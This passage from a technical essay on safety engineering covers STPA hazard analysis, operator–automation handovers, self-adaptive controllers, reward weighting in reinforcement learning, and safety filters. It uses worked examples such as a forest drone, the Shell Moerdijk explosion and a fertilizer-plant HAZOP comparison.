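According to the paper, a recommendation may keep changing as the controller reads it, be incomprehensible, or take too long to understand. If this happens often, the controller may start to ignore the software, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, or accept sequences without understanding them, which they call misuse. An analyst therefore can't tell from the software fault which way the controller will adapt. Suggested remedies include training controllers in how far to trust the software and watching for unusual patterns in what they accept.

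An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and an overloaded air traffic controller missed a chance to land it earlier. Larwood and colleagues recognise that an operator's intent and a machine's goals can conflict, but their questions about the software cover its accuracy, consistency and handling of uncertainty, not its goals.

Suppose that five aircraft are waiting to land when a sixth declares a fuel emergency, and that each landing takes three minutes. Landing the sixth aircraft first delays the other five by three minutes each, or 15 minutes in total, while landing it last delays it by 15 minutes. The software gives double weight to each minute of delay to a scheduled flight, because such delays spread to later flights, but the sixth aircraft is unscheduled, so its minutes count once. The weighted delay is 30 minutes if the sixth aircraft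 lands first and 15 if it lands last, so the software recommends landing it last.

An air traffic controller with time to think would land the emergency aircraft first, but a busy one may assume that the software has already allowed for the fuel shortage and accept its sequence. In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action is clearing the aircraft to land too late. This can happen even if the software has correct information about every aircraft and the controller knows that the sixth aircraft is short of fuel, because the controller is mistaken about how the software weighs its goals. To find this scenario, the analyst has to include the software's weights in the air traffic controller's mental model, as something the controller can get wrong.

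Designers could fix this case by giving emergencies an overriding priority in the software. For cases they haven't thought of, showing what the recommendation is based on would help, for example "minimises total delay; fuel not considered". The nurses' experience with notes suggests such a label might not be enough on a busy shift.

### Handing over a reactor

In the airport example, the person always makes the final decision. In some other systems, control passes between the person and the machine, and the transfer can be dangerous. In 2010, at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American power plant, a transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control was not completed, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

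In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) use STPA to study this problem. They distinguish five levels of automation, from manual control to full autonomy, and find that handovers matter at two of them, one where the operator and the machine share control and one where the machine runs the process while the operator supervises. Control should pass to the operator when a "fallback trigger" appears, such as a breached safety margin or a fault in the automation. The table shows some of the unsafe handovers they identified, both from machine to operator and from operator to machine.

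| | Control should pass to the operator | Control should pass to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't pass | The operator doesn't take over although a trigger is showing | The operator is incapacitated and the machine doesn't step in |
| It passes too late | The machine asks for help when the process is already in a critical phase | The machine steps in after a phase that only it can control safely has begun |

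Control can also pass when it shouldn't. An operator may take over without understanding the reactor's current state, or hand control back while a trigger is still showing.

The operator must also know, and the machine must correctly register, which of them is in control. If each acts as though the other is in control, nobody is controlling the reactor, and if both act as though they are in control, they may send it conflicting commands. The first problem occurs in Thomas's example of the driver who unknowingly switched off the self-parking system by touching the wheel.

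Mascherona and colleagues' list of causes for the machine includes faulty sensors, gaps in training data and wrong priorities, such as attending to a less safety-critical task. Their list for the operator includes too much or too little trust, poor training and distraction, but nothing about priorities. Harrington's templates do the reverse, with prompts about conflicting goals only for people. An operator may trust the machine the right amount, see the trigger and still wait, because taking over means cutting the plant's output and the last three requests to do so turned out to be unnecessary.

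The braking formula from earlier can represent this disagreement. Suppose the machine asks the operator to take over whenever it estimates the chance of a real problem at more than 1%. The operator, who has to answer for lost production, would rather wait until the chance is above 10%. If both estimate the chance at 5%, the machine will request a takeover that the operator doesn't yet want to make. A designer won't discover this conflict from a specification that states only that "the operator takes over on request". The designer could compare the two thresholds in simulator trials and then make taking over less risky for the operator, for instance by guaranteeing that nobody will be criticised for an unnecessary takeover.

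Even a willing operator may be out of practice. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the skills to do so. The first question also applies to the safety operator in the Uber test car. Bye nevertheless thinks that human reliability analysts can keep most of their modern methods, because these start from the person's role and not from the technology. He may be right, but the nurses' results suggest that an analyst would need at least two human error probabilities for a task done with AI, one for when the AI is right and one for when it is wrong.

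Bye also suggests keeping operators alert by having a language model give them good and bad advice in random order, which he calls a wild idea. They would have to think about every suggestion before acting on it. Someone should first check that operators can tell the good advice from the bad, since the nurses often couldn't.

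## Automated controllers that adapt or learn

Some automated controllers change their own settings while they run. Such a *self-adaptive system* has a managed system that does the work and a managing system that monitors it and reconfigures it when conditions change. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that has to detect the edges of pavements. Pavements vary from city to city, and a council may suddenly paint some of the edges red. The managed system finds the pavement and drives along it, and the managing system changes its settings when the pavement or the weather changes.

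An adaptive controller can make a system safer or more dangerous. An ordinary industrial controller works well within a limited range of conditions, and someone has to retune it when conditions leave that range. *A Comparison of Hazards and Efficiencies of Conventional and Adaptive Control Algorithms* (2019) used STPA to compare such a controller with an adaptive one, on a pipeline where mixed oil and gas can flow in dangerous slugs. The adaptive controller needs less attention from operators, which may remove some hazards, but its complexity may introduce others.

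### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types by what engineers can show about their safety before the system runs. They illustrate each type with a water heater. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for over two seconds. The managing system adjusts the heater's controller, aiming to reach a newly raised temperature setting within 60 seconds.

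| Type | What engineers can show in advance | Water heater example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation doesn't affect any safety function | An independent monitor closes a valve and cuts the power if the water gets too hot, whatever the managing system does |
| I | Every available configuration is safe in all the conditions the system is meant for | The managing system chooses among ten controller settings, all of them safe |
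| II | Each available configuration is safe under stated conditions | One of the ten settings heats aggressively and is safe only if the incoming water is fast-flowing and below 2 °C |
| III | Engineers can't check every configuration in advance | The managing system generates new neural networks to control the heating and tests each one in simulation before using it |

In the Type III example, the managing system also monitors for warning signs. It resets the controller if the water has spent too long within 5% of the limit, such as 60 seconds in the past hour.

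Whether an adaptation uses machine learning doesn't determine its type. If learning software chooses among ten settings that are all safe in every condition, a bad choice may heat the water slowly but can't overheat it. Likewise, if every option is safe, how the managing system weighs speed against economy doesn't affect safety, so engineers don't need to predict it.

That is a good reason to build systems this way where possible. Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend the independent monitor for a real heater. They say their heater stands in for more complicated systems where such a monitor isn't feasible. For example, a delivery robot halfway across a road can't make itself safe by switching off.

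### Goals in the control structure

A year later, Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended STPA to these systems. The analyst classifies each adaptation and draws the control structure in seven steps:

1. Draw the managed system and the managing system as two boxes.
2. Open up the managed system to show its process and any controllers, sensors and actuators.
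3. Add outside commands and disturbances.
4. Add the probes that collect data from the managed system and the effectors that reconfigure it.
5. Open up the managing system. A Monitor records what is happening, an Analyzer checks whether the goals are being met and generates options, a Planner selects one, and an Executor applies it.
6. Add the Knowledge, a shared store with models of the managed system, its environment and the goals, plus working models for making predictions.
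7. Add any higher controller that can change the goals.

Goals therefore have a definite place in the diagram, unlike in Leveson's standard loop. The managing system normally changes the rules, and the higher controller can change the goals. For Type III adaptations, the analyst has to consider whether outdated or conflicting stored goals could cause the Analyzer to offer unsafe options.

One of the paper's three applications is DeltaIoT, a network of wireless sensors that reports incidents to security staff. The hazards are missing and inaccurate reports. The adaptations are Type III because the network has no fixed list of configurations to choose from. In one loss scenario, interference prevents some sensors from transmitting. The Planner receives several options, but none satisfies all of the conflicting goals, so it produces no plan. The network remains unchanged, and the staff receive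 no report when an incident occurs.

The scenario doesn't specify which goals conflict, but suppose one limits lost messages and another limits battery use. Overcoming the interference takes a stronger signal, which uses more battery than the second goal allows. Almost anyone would sacrifice the batteries, but the Planner has no rule that allows this. Ranking the two goals in advance would fix the problem.

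Diemert and Weber found 29 unsafe control actions in DeltaIoT and wrote 33 loss scenarios and 48 safety measures. They wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action because there are too many possible combinations to list.

Their prompt about goals is useful but narrow, because it covers only goals that are out of date or in conflict. Goals can be up to date and compatible and still have the wrong weights. For example, the network might save battery by weakening its signals until reports from distant sensors often arrive late, and the prompt would not lead an analyst to this problem.

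The prompt should also cover Type II. Suppose the heater is using its aggressive setting when the incoming water warms up. Only gentler settings are now safe, but none of them reaches the chosen temperature within 60 seconds. A Planner that treats the 60-second goal as mandatory would leave the dangerous setting in place. Under the Type II guidance, analysts look for incorrect or inconsistent models in the Knowledge, which could include the goals, but the guidance doesn't mention goals by name.

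The method applies before a system runs, and only to systems with this kind of managing system. The three applications show that analysts can use it. Diemert and Weber did not test whether different analysts would reach the same results, or whether the method finds more than plain STPA.

### What a reward decides

In a managing system of this kind, the goals are at least written down somewhere. A learned policy has no such store. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for getting from what it observes to what it does. The aim is to find the policy π* with the highest expected total reward:

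π* = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

The designers have to express everything they want from the agent in that one total. Adding up the rewards fixes how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, even for pairs of goals that nobody thought of comparing. The choice of γ also sets a trade-off between sooner and later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for only about 13% as much as the same penalty now.

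*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that earns reward for getting closer to its destination. It loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting an obstacle, so one collision reduces its reward as much as 100 steps in unsafe zones.

The safety requirements, written before the reward, allow at most 20 steps in unsafe zones per trip and collisions on at most 10% of trips. The reward deducts 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision. A route that spends 20 steps in unsafe zones with no risk of collision therefore loses 2 points, while a route that avoids the zones but has a 15% chance of a collision has an expected loss of 1.5. Ignoring discounting and the progress lost in a crash, these penalties unintentionally favor the second route, even though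 a vehicle that always drove this way would exceed the collision limit.

The developers tested the trained vehicle with objects placed at random. A separate team, whose test plan the developers hadn't seen, also started the vehicle 20 to 30 centimetres from an obstacle.

| | Requirement | 1,000 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
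| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 23.48 |
| Ended in a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general test but failed two of the three requirements in the targeted one. Its collision rate hardly changed, while it spent much longer in unsafe zones. A vehicle trained to treat one collision as equivalent to 100 steps in an unsafe zone might well behave like this, though a difficult starting position could have the same effect. Passing the general test is also weak evidence that the vehicle met the requirement limiting the steps on each trip, because the team checked the average. An average of 15.94 steps may include many trips with more than 20.

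Some published driving rewards have much worse exchange rates. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) were able to score simple trips under nine of them. Under seven of the nine, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Suppose that a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores −400. If p is the chance of success, driving scores better when

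100p − 400(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 0.8. The car could crash on almost one trip in five, or about once every 45 kilometres, and still be worth sending out. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest tolerated 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game.)

Researchers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because an agent that crashes constantly in early training may otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. But all eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. They had judged the car's behaviour in their own tests but had not necessarily examined the exchange rates between goals. They also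 had no standard to follow, since *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that none of the safety standards it considered defines safety in a form that designers could use in a reward.

The problem persists in newer work. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent stuck behind an obstacle may earn more reward by hitting it once the total penalty for waiting exceeds the collision penalty. Their own reward function arranges the driving objectives in a hierarchy but still adds them together, with weights of 1 for progress, 1/4 for driving style and 1/16 for comfort. They note that giving progress the lowest weight could produce a car that never moves.

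They then added a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles and obstacles. At simulated junctions with half the maximum traffic, this reduced collisions from 35.5% of runs to 19.6%, but the car left the road in 7.3% of runs, up from 0.2%. This increase would have been hard to predict from the penalties alone, because leaving the road was penalized at least as heavily as any collision. Since the reward only determines what training optimizes, engineers still have to test what the agent has learned.

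### RL-STPA and the forest drone

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) build a hazard analysis around such tests because ordinary STPA needs commands that an analyst can examine one at a time, whereas a trained network is a single mapping from observations to actions. They demonstrate the method on a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package through a forest. The quadcopter must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, deliver within half a metre of the target and fly no faster than 15 metres per second.

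The analysis starts with losses and hazards, as usual. One hazard is breaking the minimum separation. The researchers divide the mission into three phases: take-off and flight between points, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They test each phase separately but train the drone on the whole mission with one reward, because training on separate pieces might lose strategies that span several phases.

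The published results cover obstacle avoidance, where the drone has to reach a target on the other side of a tree. The researchers treat "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action and check it against STPA's four types of unsafe control action. For example, the drone may swerve when nothing is there or react too weakly.

The researchers then run perturbation tests, changing the conditions to see when the drone fails. These tests can include noisy or partly blocked sensors, delayed signals, sluggish motors, wind and fog, but the published ones vary only the wind and the number of trees, with 20 runs per scenario.

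| Wind speed (metres per second) | Runs in which the drone avoided a single tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 (medium) | 55% |
| 18 (heavy) | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs.

The last stage feeds these findings back into the design. The researchers recommend using the current drone only in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those it trained on. To make a more capable drone, they added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and trained it for 3 million more steps at each wind level, on top of the original 20 million. The cycle of tests should then start again. The paper gives no results after retraining, so it doesn't show whether these changes made the drone safer or how they affected its speed.

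Twenty runs are enough to show that wind is a serious problem, since a fall in the success rate from 100% to 55% is too large to be chance. They are too few to support finer distinctions. The true success rate in medium wind could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%, so the further drop to 40% may be chance. Even 20 successes out of 20 could occur with a true failure rate of up to 14%. At 4.5 metres per second, which the researchers consider acceptable, the true failure rate could be above 20%. More runs would be easy to do, as Imrie and colleagues' 1,000 trials show, but they would still be simulated, and real forests have gusts and branches that the simulator may lack.

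### A trade-off or a missing penalty?

In the calm baseline, the drone got past the tree in all 20 runs but broke the minimum separation. The success rate was 100% even though a hazard had occurred by the paper's definitions. This undermines the conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions like the baseline.

The drone may have traded clearance for a quicker route, if the reward penalised closeness but the time saved was worth more. The reward may instead have had no penalty for closeness, in which case passing at 20 centimetres scored the same as passing at 30 and any slightly shorter path scored higher. Or the drone may have been unable to fly accurately enough, whatever the reward.

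A missing or very weak penalty for closeness seems the most likely explanation. Senczyszyn and colleagues describe the original reward as covering "basic safety constraints" without giving its formula, and they added the penalty for closeness only after these tests. If the original reward had no such penalty, the designers had still made a trade-off by default, because leaving a goal out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Any gain in speed, however small, is then worth any loss of clearance that doesn't end in a crash.

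The researchers could tell these explanations apart by retraining the drone with several sizes of penalty and comparing clearance with flight time. If a tiny penalty restored the 0.25 metres and barely lengthened the flights, the original reward had left that clearance out. If clearance improved only as flights became longer, the two goals would conflict, and someone would have to decide between them. If no penalty helped, the drone would need better sensors, better control or more training.

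A penalty also doesn't turn the minimum separation into a limit. To score the trained drone's clearance, the researchers used the formula

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. At 0.20 metres the penalty is 1 point, and on contact it is 5. Suppose the drone trained with this formula, applied at every step. A shortcut that passed a tree at 0.20 metres for three steps would cost 3 points, and it would pay off if it saved more than 3 points' worth of time. Designers who want an actual limit can use constrained training, which maximises the reward while capping the expected cost of violations, or add a safety filter. Even constrained training usually caps an average, so single flights may still break the limit.

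### Modelling goals and sampling behaviour

RL-STPA keeps STPA's tables but replaces the analysis of the control structure with experiments, which loses information. A control structure for the forest drone would include whoever decides that the wind is calm enough to fly, whoever sets the reward, and whoever finds out when the drone has come too close to a tree. The tests cover only the drone. The researchers attribute most failures to avoidance that was too weak or too strong, but this describes what the drone did, and a loss scenario should explain why. They acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have limited insight into causes.

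Other methods keep the control structure and extend it to cover development. Of the 31 earlier applications of STPA surveyed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. The paper's own method, DeepSTPA, treats the developer as a controller and designing the reward as a control action. "Incomplete reward function design" is then an unsafe control action, which occurs, for example, when a developer forgets a secondary goal. An analyst using this heading on the forest drone would have had a good chance of noticing the missing clearance penalty before the first flight. However, the heading does not cover goals that are included but given the wrong weight.

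Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, do address weights. They analyse a motorway driving system trained as a whole, from the design of its training scenarios to its use on the road. One unsafe control action they list is optimising the system for efficient cruising at the expense of safety where slip roads merge. Another is poor prediction of other cars' lane changes, and one cause they list for it is that the training objective gives such predictions too little weight. These entries come closer to analysing a trade-off than anything in DeepSTPA or RL-STPA. But the published tables give no causes for the preference for cruising, and Kou and colleagues did not test whether a trained system would show it.

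*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) splits the goals between two controllers. In the planned flight test, a learned autopilot flies in formation with a piloted aircraft, while an independent safety filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) similarly treats the technical safeguards and human oversight around a learned component as controllers.

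| Work | How it represents goals | How it tests behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | A stored model of goals, which may be out of date or in conflict | No tests |
| *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* | The reward, from which a developer may omit a goal | No tests |
| Kou and colleagues | Priorities and weights in training | No tests |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Mission goals for the learned autopilot, safety limits for the filter | A proposed flight test |
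| Imrie and colleagues | Requirements written before the reward, with those that oppose the main goal marked | Thousands of simulated trials, some of them targeted |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | One reward for the whole mission, not analysed in advance | 20 simulated runs per scenario |

Imrie and colleagues come closest to doing both, although their method starts from a HAZOP rather than STPA. Before training, they mark the limits on collisions and unsafe zones as requirements that work against reaching the destination, so engineers know where to expect trade-offs.

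The two approaches would work better together, because testers can use a list of goals to choose what to test. For the forest drone, an analyst could compare the reward with the safety constraints to see whether the reward includes a weight for clearance. The testers could then arrange the trees so that the route with proper clearance takes twice as long as flying through a gap that is barely wide enough. Wind makes the drone's task harder, but this layout would put speed in conflict with safety, which none of the published runs did deliberately.

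## What designers cannot foresee and how behaviour is bounded

Testers can arrange trees so that a drone's speed conflicts with its clearance, but only after someone has thought of that conflict. People miss scenarios for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. They may all hold the same false belief, or they may know every relevant fact but never connect two of them. Their analysis may also be correct when they finish it but wrong a few years later because the system has changed.

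### A belief from 1977

The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant stemmed from a belief that ethylbenzene, the liquid that warmed the reactors, could not react with the catalyst. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* traces how this belief lasted 37 years. CAST is the accident-analysis counterpart of STPA. Leveson worked from the official Dutch investigation, the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

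According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society, a 1977 test at 130 °C found no reaction with the catalyst then in use. Shell tested a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, but mainly for normal production and not for a restart. In 2011 the manufacturer altered its process, which left considerably more hexavalent chromium compounds in the catalyst pellets. It listed the new composition on its safety sheet but did not point out the change. When Shell staff screened the pellets for risk in 2014, they assumed the properties had not changed and ran no laboratory tests.

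Safety studies had skipped the heating phase because everyone considered it low risk. A study in 2000 analysed the ten accident scenarios that the law required, and none involved this unit. KIVI also reports a talk by Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell, who explained that the company's tests for runaway reactions had left out this reaction because staff considered the liquid inert. Because staff used this belief to decide what to test, they did not run a test that could have corrected it.

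In 2010, a reactor of the same design in Nanhai, China, had already overheated during the same phase, reaching many hundreds of degrees above the Moerdijk reactors' design temperature. The operators suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak, and the company didn't revise its estimate of how hot a runaway could get. So not quite everyone shared the belief, but the operators' doubts never made it into the hazard analysis.

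On the night of the explosion, the panel operator began heating after the liquid had circulated steadily for 45 minutes. The design data specified a rise of 30 °C per hour, but the work instructions didn't mention this, and the operators and a process engineer had agreed on 50 °C per hour. When the temperature seemed to be rising too slowly, the operator added heat. Alarms kept sounding, as they had in earlier restarts. The pressure then rose from 7 bar to at least 93 bar within about two minutes. A court later fined Shell €2.5 million for taking too few precautions, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

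A better model of the operators' goals would probably not have prevented this. The operators wanted to get on with the restart, and as far as they knew, faster heating was no less safe. In the braking formula, this amounts to setting p to zero, so even an enormous H has no effect. They lacked a fresh test, or someone who didn't share their belief. Den Hollander similarly concluded that design teams must let outsiders help review their experiments.

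STPA might have helped a little. An analyst who believed the catalyst was inert would not have listed the reaction as a cause. But in the third step the analyst only has to identify when a command is dangerous, and closing the outlet to the flare is dangerous whenever gas is building up, whatever its source. Leveson says the clash between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it looks like a "predictable design flaw". The designers would still have had to estimate how fast gas could build up, and they would have based that estimate on the belief that the catalyst was inert.

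### A missing requirement in a fertilizer plant

Designers can overlook a combination of settings even if everything they believe about the system is true. Twenty valves, each either open or shut, can be set in more than a million ways, and no team can discuss them all.

Jamal and colleagues (2022), whose work Leveson describes, compared HAZOP and STPA on a real system that removed carbon dioxide from gas in a fertilizer plant. The system had both automatic and human controls. Before startup, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked it. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, mostly about matters such as interlocks, alarms and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because there was no requirement for the valve supplying seal gas to close whenever the methanator, another part of the plant, shut down automatically. None of the 436 actions covered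 that requirement.

A second team then applied STPA using only the design information available before start-up, and nobody told it about the fire. It had less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had, and it knew the plant less well, although it could ask questions. Both methods found physical problems such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, only the STPA results included the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that followed it. STPA also covered problems that the HAZOP had not considered adequately, such as unsafe or missing logic in the automatic controllers, feedback that a controller needed but didn't get, and untested assumptions about what operators would do. These problems also included conflicting commands, for example when an automatic shutdown occurs just as an operator orders a valve to open.

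This is better evidence than most comparisons of hazard analysis methods, because the teams were expert, the flaw was real, and neither team knew the answer. It shows that STPA can find an important requirement that a careful HAZOP missed.

The comparison can't establish how often that happens, because it used a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something. HAZOP therefore could not do better than STPA on the main question. A matching test would start with a plant that had an accident after an STPA. Leveson, who invented STPA, gives no total for its recommendations to compare with the 436, so it is hard to judge how many engineers would have had to sift through. She also says that very few scientific comparisons exist and asks for more.

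A second STPA team might have reached different findings, because analysts can draw the control structure in more than one way. Leveson's diagram of Moerdijk includes the catalyst supplier. Another analyst could reasonably include only the plant, and would then have nothing in the diagram to prompt them to ask what happens if the supplier changes the catalyst's recipe without clearly saying so. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, lists that among the root causes.

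Leveson had to guess at parts of Shell's organisation and says her diagram almost surely doesn't match it. She thinks this matters little because somebody should have held each responsibility. Her reasoning is fair when an analyst is looking for duties that nobody carried out, but less so when a scenario depends on who tells whom. In the Halden studies, teams using the same method of human reliability analysis reached different results. STPA analysts probably vary at least as much, since they build the model as well as interpret it. Two analysts could draw the structure separately and compare their diagrams before continuing, which would take perhaps a day.

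### Why controllers need so many responses

One response to poor foresight is to build a controller that can cope with surprises. According to the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, a controller needs enough different responses to match the variety of the disturbances it faces.

Suppose a disturbance can push the pressure in a vessel above its target by any whole number of bar from 1 to 12. The controller has three valve settings, which lower the pressure by 4, 8 or 12 bar.

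| Disturbance | Best setting | Pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 bar above target | Lower by 4 | 0 to 3 bar below target |
| 5 to 8 bar above target | Lower by 8 | 0 to 3 bar below target |
| 9 to 12 bar above target | Lower by 12 | 0 to 3 bar below target |

However cleverly the controller chooses, at least four different results remain possible. In general, if there are D disturbances and R responses, and no single response brings two disturbances to the same result, then

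number of possible results ≥ D / R

Here that is 12/3 = 4. To hit the target every time, the controller would need twelve settings.

But more settings make a controller's behaviour harder to predict. Over five decisions, a controller with three settings has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of actions, while one with twelve has 12⁵ = 248,832. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, describes the same dilemma for modern systems, which must be adaptive enough to survive surprises and constrained enough to stay safe and controllable.

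The dilemma is milder for safety than for performance. If a pressure 3 bar below target does no harm, three settings are enough to keep the vessel safe, and the other nine only make the control more precise. Similarly, Diemert and Weber's heater has ten safe settings, and for safety it doesn't matter which one it uses. Engineers could therefore give the main controller all the responses it can use and add a much simpler mechanism that only keeps the system within safe limits.

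### Limiting behaviour instead of predicting it

If engineers can block every action that would break a safety limit, they don't need to know how a controller weighs its goals. A door switch that cuts the power when the door opens protects careful and reckless people equally well, so nobody has to predict which of them will open it. This is a strong objection to the case for modelling trade-offs. It is stronger still if designers can't list the contexts in which a controller will change its priorities, because they would then do better to rely on a limit that also holds in the contexts they didn't list. STAMP itself treats safety as the enforcement of constraints.

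A safety filter applies this idea to a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues analyse one for their planned flight test, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. They cite an estimate that conventional testing of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours. The filter works as follows, many times over during a flight:

1. The network proposes a command, such as a change of speed.
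2. The filter takes this command and the current state of both aircraft.
3. It checks the command against every limit, including the minimum distance to the leader and the edge of the test area.
4. If the command satisfies them all, the filter passes it on unchanged.
5. If it doesn't, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the one proposed and sends that.

In symbols, the filter sends the command u that minimises

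‖u_proposed − u‖²

while satisfying a *barrier constraint* for each limit. If h is the margin by which the limit holds, the constraint is

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the wingman must stay at least 150 metres from the leader. Then h is the gap in metres minus 150. If α(h) is 0.1 × h per second, the gap may close at no more than 0.1 × h metres per second.

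| Gap (metres) | Fastest closing speed allowed (m/s) | Network asks for | Filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 150 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The network can value a quick arrival over a wide gap as much as it likes, and the aircraft will still slow down.

The example assumes that the wingman can change speed instantly. In reality, an aircraft closing at 40 metres per second that can slow by 2 metres per second each second needs 40²/(2 × 2) = 400 metres to stop closing. At a gap of 450 metres, three times the minimum, it has only 300 metres to spare and will certainly break the limit. Designers therefore have to define h so that it is positive only in states from which the aircraft can always stay safe. Defining h is the difficult part of building a filter, but engineers can check a few such formulas far more thoroughly than they can check a neural network.

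Other designs intervene more abruptly. A switching filter replaces the controller's command with a pre-planned manoeuvre until the danger passes, and a latched filter keeps control until specified conditions hold. Hobbs and colleagues would also put a safety pilot on board and use the test aircraft's own safety trips, which turn off the experimental system if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions.

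### Where the limits fall short

The filter's protection depends on conditions that Hobbs and colleagues set out. The test takes place by day in good weather, and the leader stays close to a planned manoeuvre. The only other aircraft nearby is one taking photographs from a safe distance. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over. So a person with goals of their own protects the filter's assumptions. A pilot who has already interrupted the test twice for aircraft that turned away might wait a little longer before taking over the third time.

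The right value for some limits depends on the situation. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues give an example from jet engines in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*. Pulsations in an engine's airflow, called surge, can cut the thrust or destroy the engine, so designers keep a margin from the conditions that cause them. In the example, the margin is 6.6% in expected conditions. When the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, the margin drops to 1%, and the figure for turbine blade temperature rises from 813 °C to 1,730 °C. A filter that always enforced the first limits would protect the engine but might prevent the aircraft from avoiding the collision.

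Designers could give the filter both sets of limits and a rule for switching between them. That rule would contain the trade-off, because someone would have to decide how likely a collision must be before it is worth risking the engine. Setting the braking threshold, in a different part of the system, requires the same kind of decision.

Limits can also conflict, as the limit on the flare outlet at Moerdijk did with the need to release gas. The plant's other protections were physically separate from the controls they backed up, but both relied on the same belief about the catalyst. Designers expected a runaway reaction to add only a few bar, and they sized the relief valves for a fault in the hydrogen feed, which was the wrong scenario. The emergency depressurising system was meant to bring the pressure down within half an hour, and an operator had to start it by hand. Even when a safety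 filter is independent of the main controller, engineers can make the same mistake in designing both.

Even when a limit is correct and the filter works, the controller's weights affect how much the aircraft relies on the filter. A network weighted mostly towards arriving quickly will keep issuing commands that exceed the limit, so the aircraft will spend much of its approach at the limit. If the designers have set that limit slightly wrong, this aircraft is exposed to the error for much longer than one whose network is weighted towards staying further back.

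The objection holds where engineers can measure the hazard, fix the limit in advance and be sure that a safe action always exists. For such hazards, they should build the limit first and model the controller's trade-offs as a refinement. For other hazards, someone must still weigh goals when setting, switching, maintaining or overriding a limit. Analysts have as much reason to examine that person's trade-offs as the main controller's.

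### Keeping the analysis up to date

Leveson's leading indicators should warn when an assumption behind a limit or an analysis stops being true. At Moerdijk, managers judged safety mainly by counting leaks. They took a large fall in leaks as a sign that the plant was getting safer, but a leak count can't show whether a catalyst is inert. Leveson suggests an indicator that would have checked for changes in the catalyst, and several more could be drawn from her accident analysis.

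| Assumption | What could have shown that it no longer held |
|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene can't react with the catalyst | The new composition on the supplier's safety sheet |
| A runaway could raise the pressure and temperature only a little | The temperature at Nanhai in 2010 |
| Experienced operators will handle each restart | A staff list showing that neither the operator nor the team leader had done this kind of restart before |
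| Operators will heat the unit at 30 °C per hour | A display of the heating rate, which the control room lacked |

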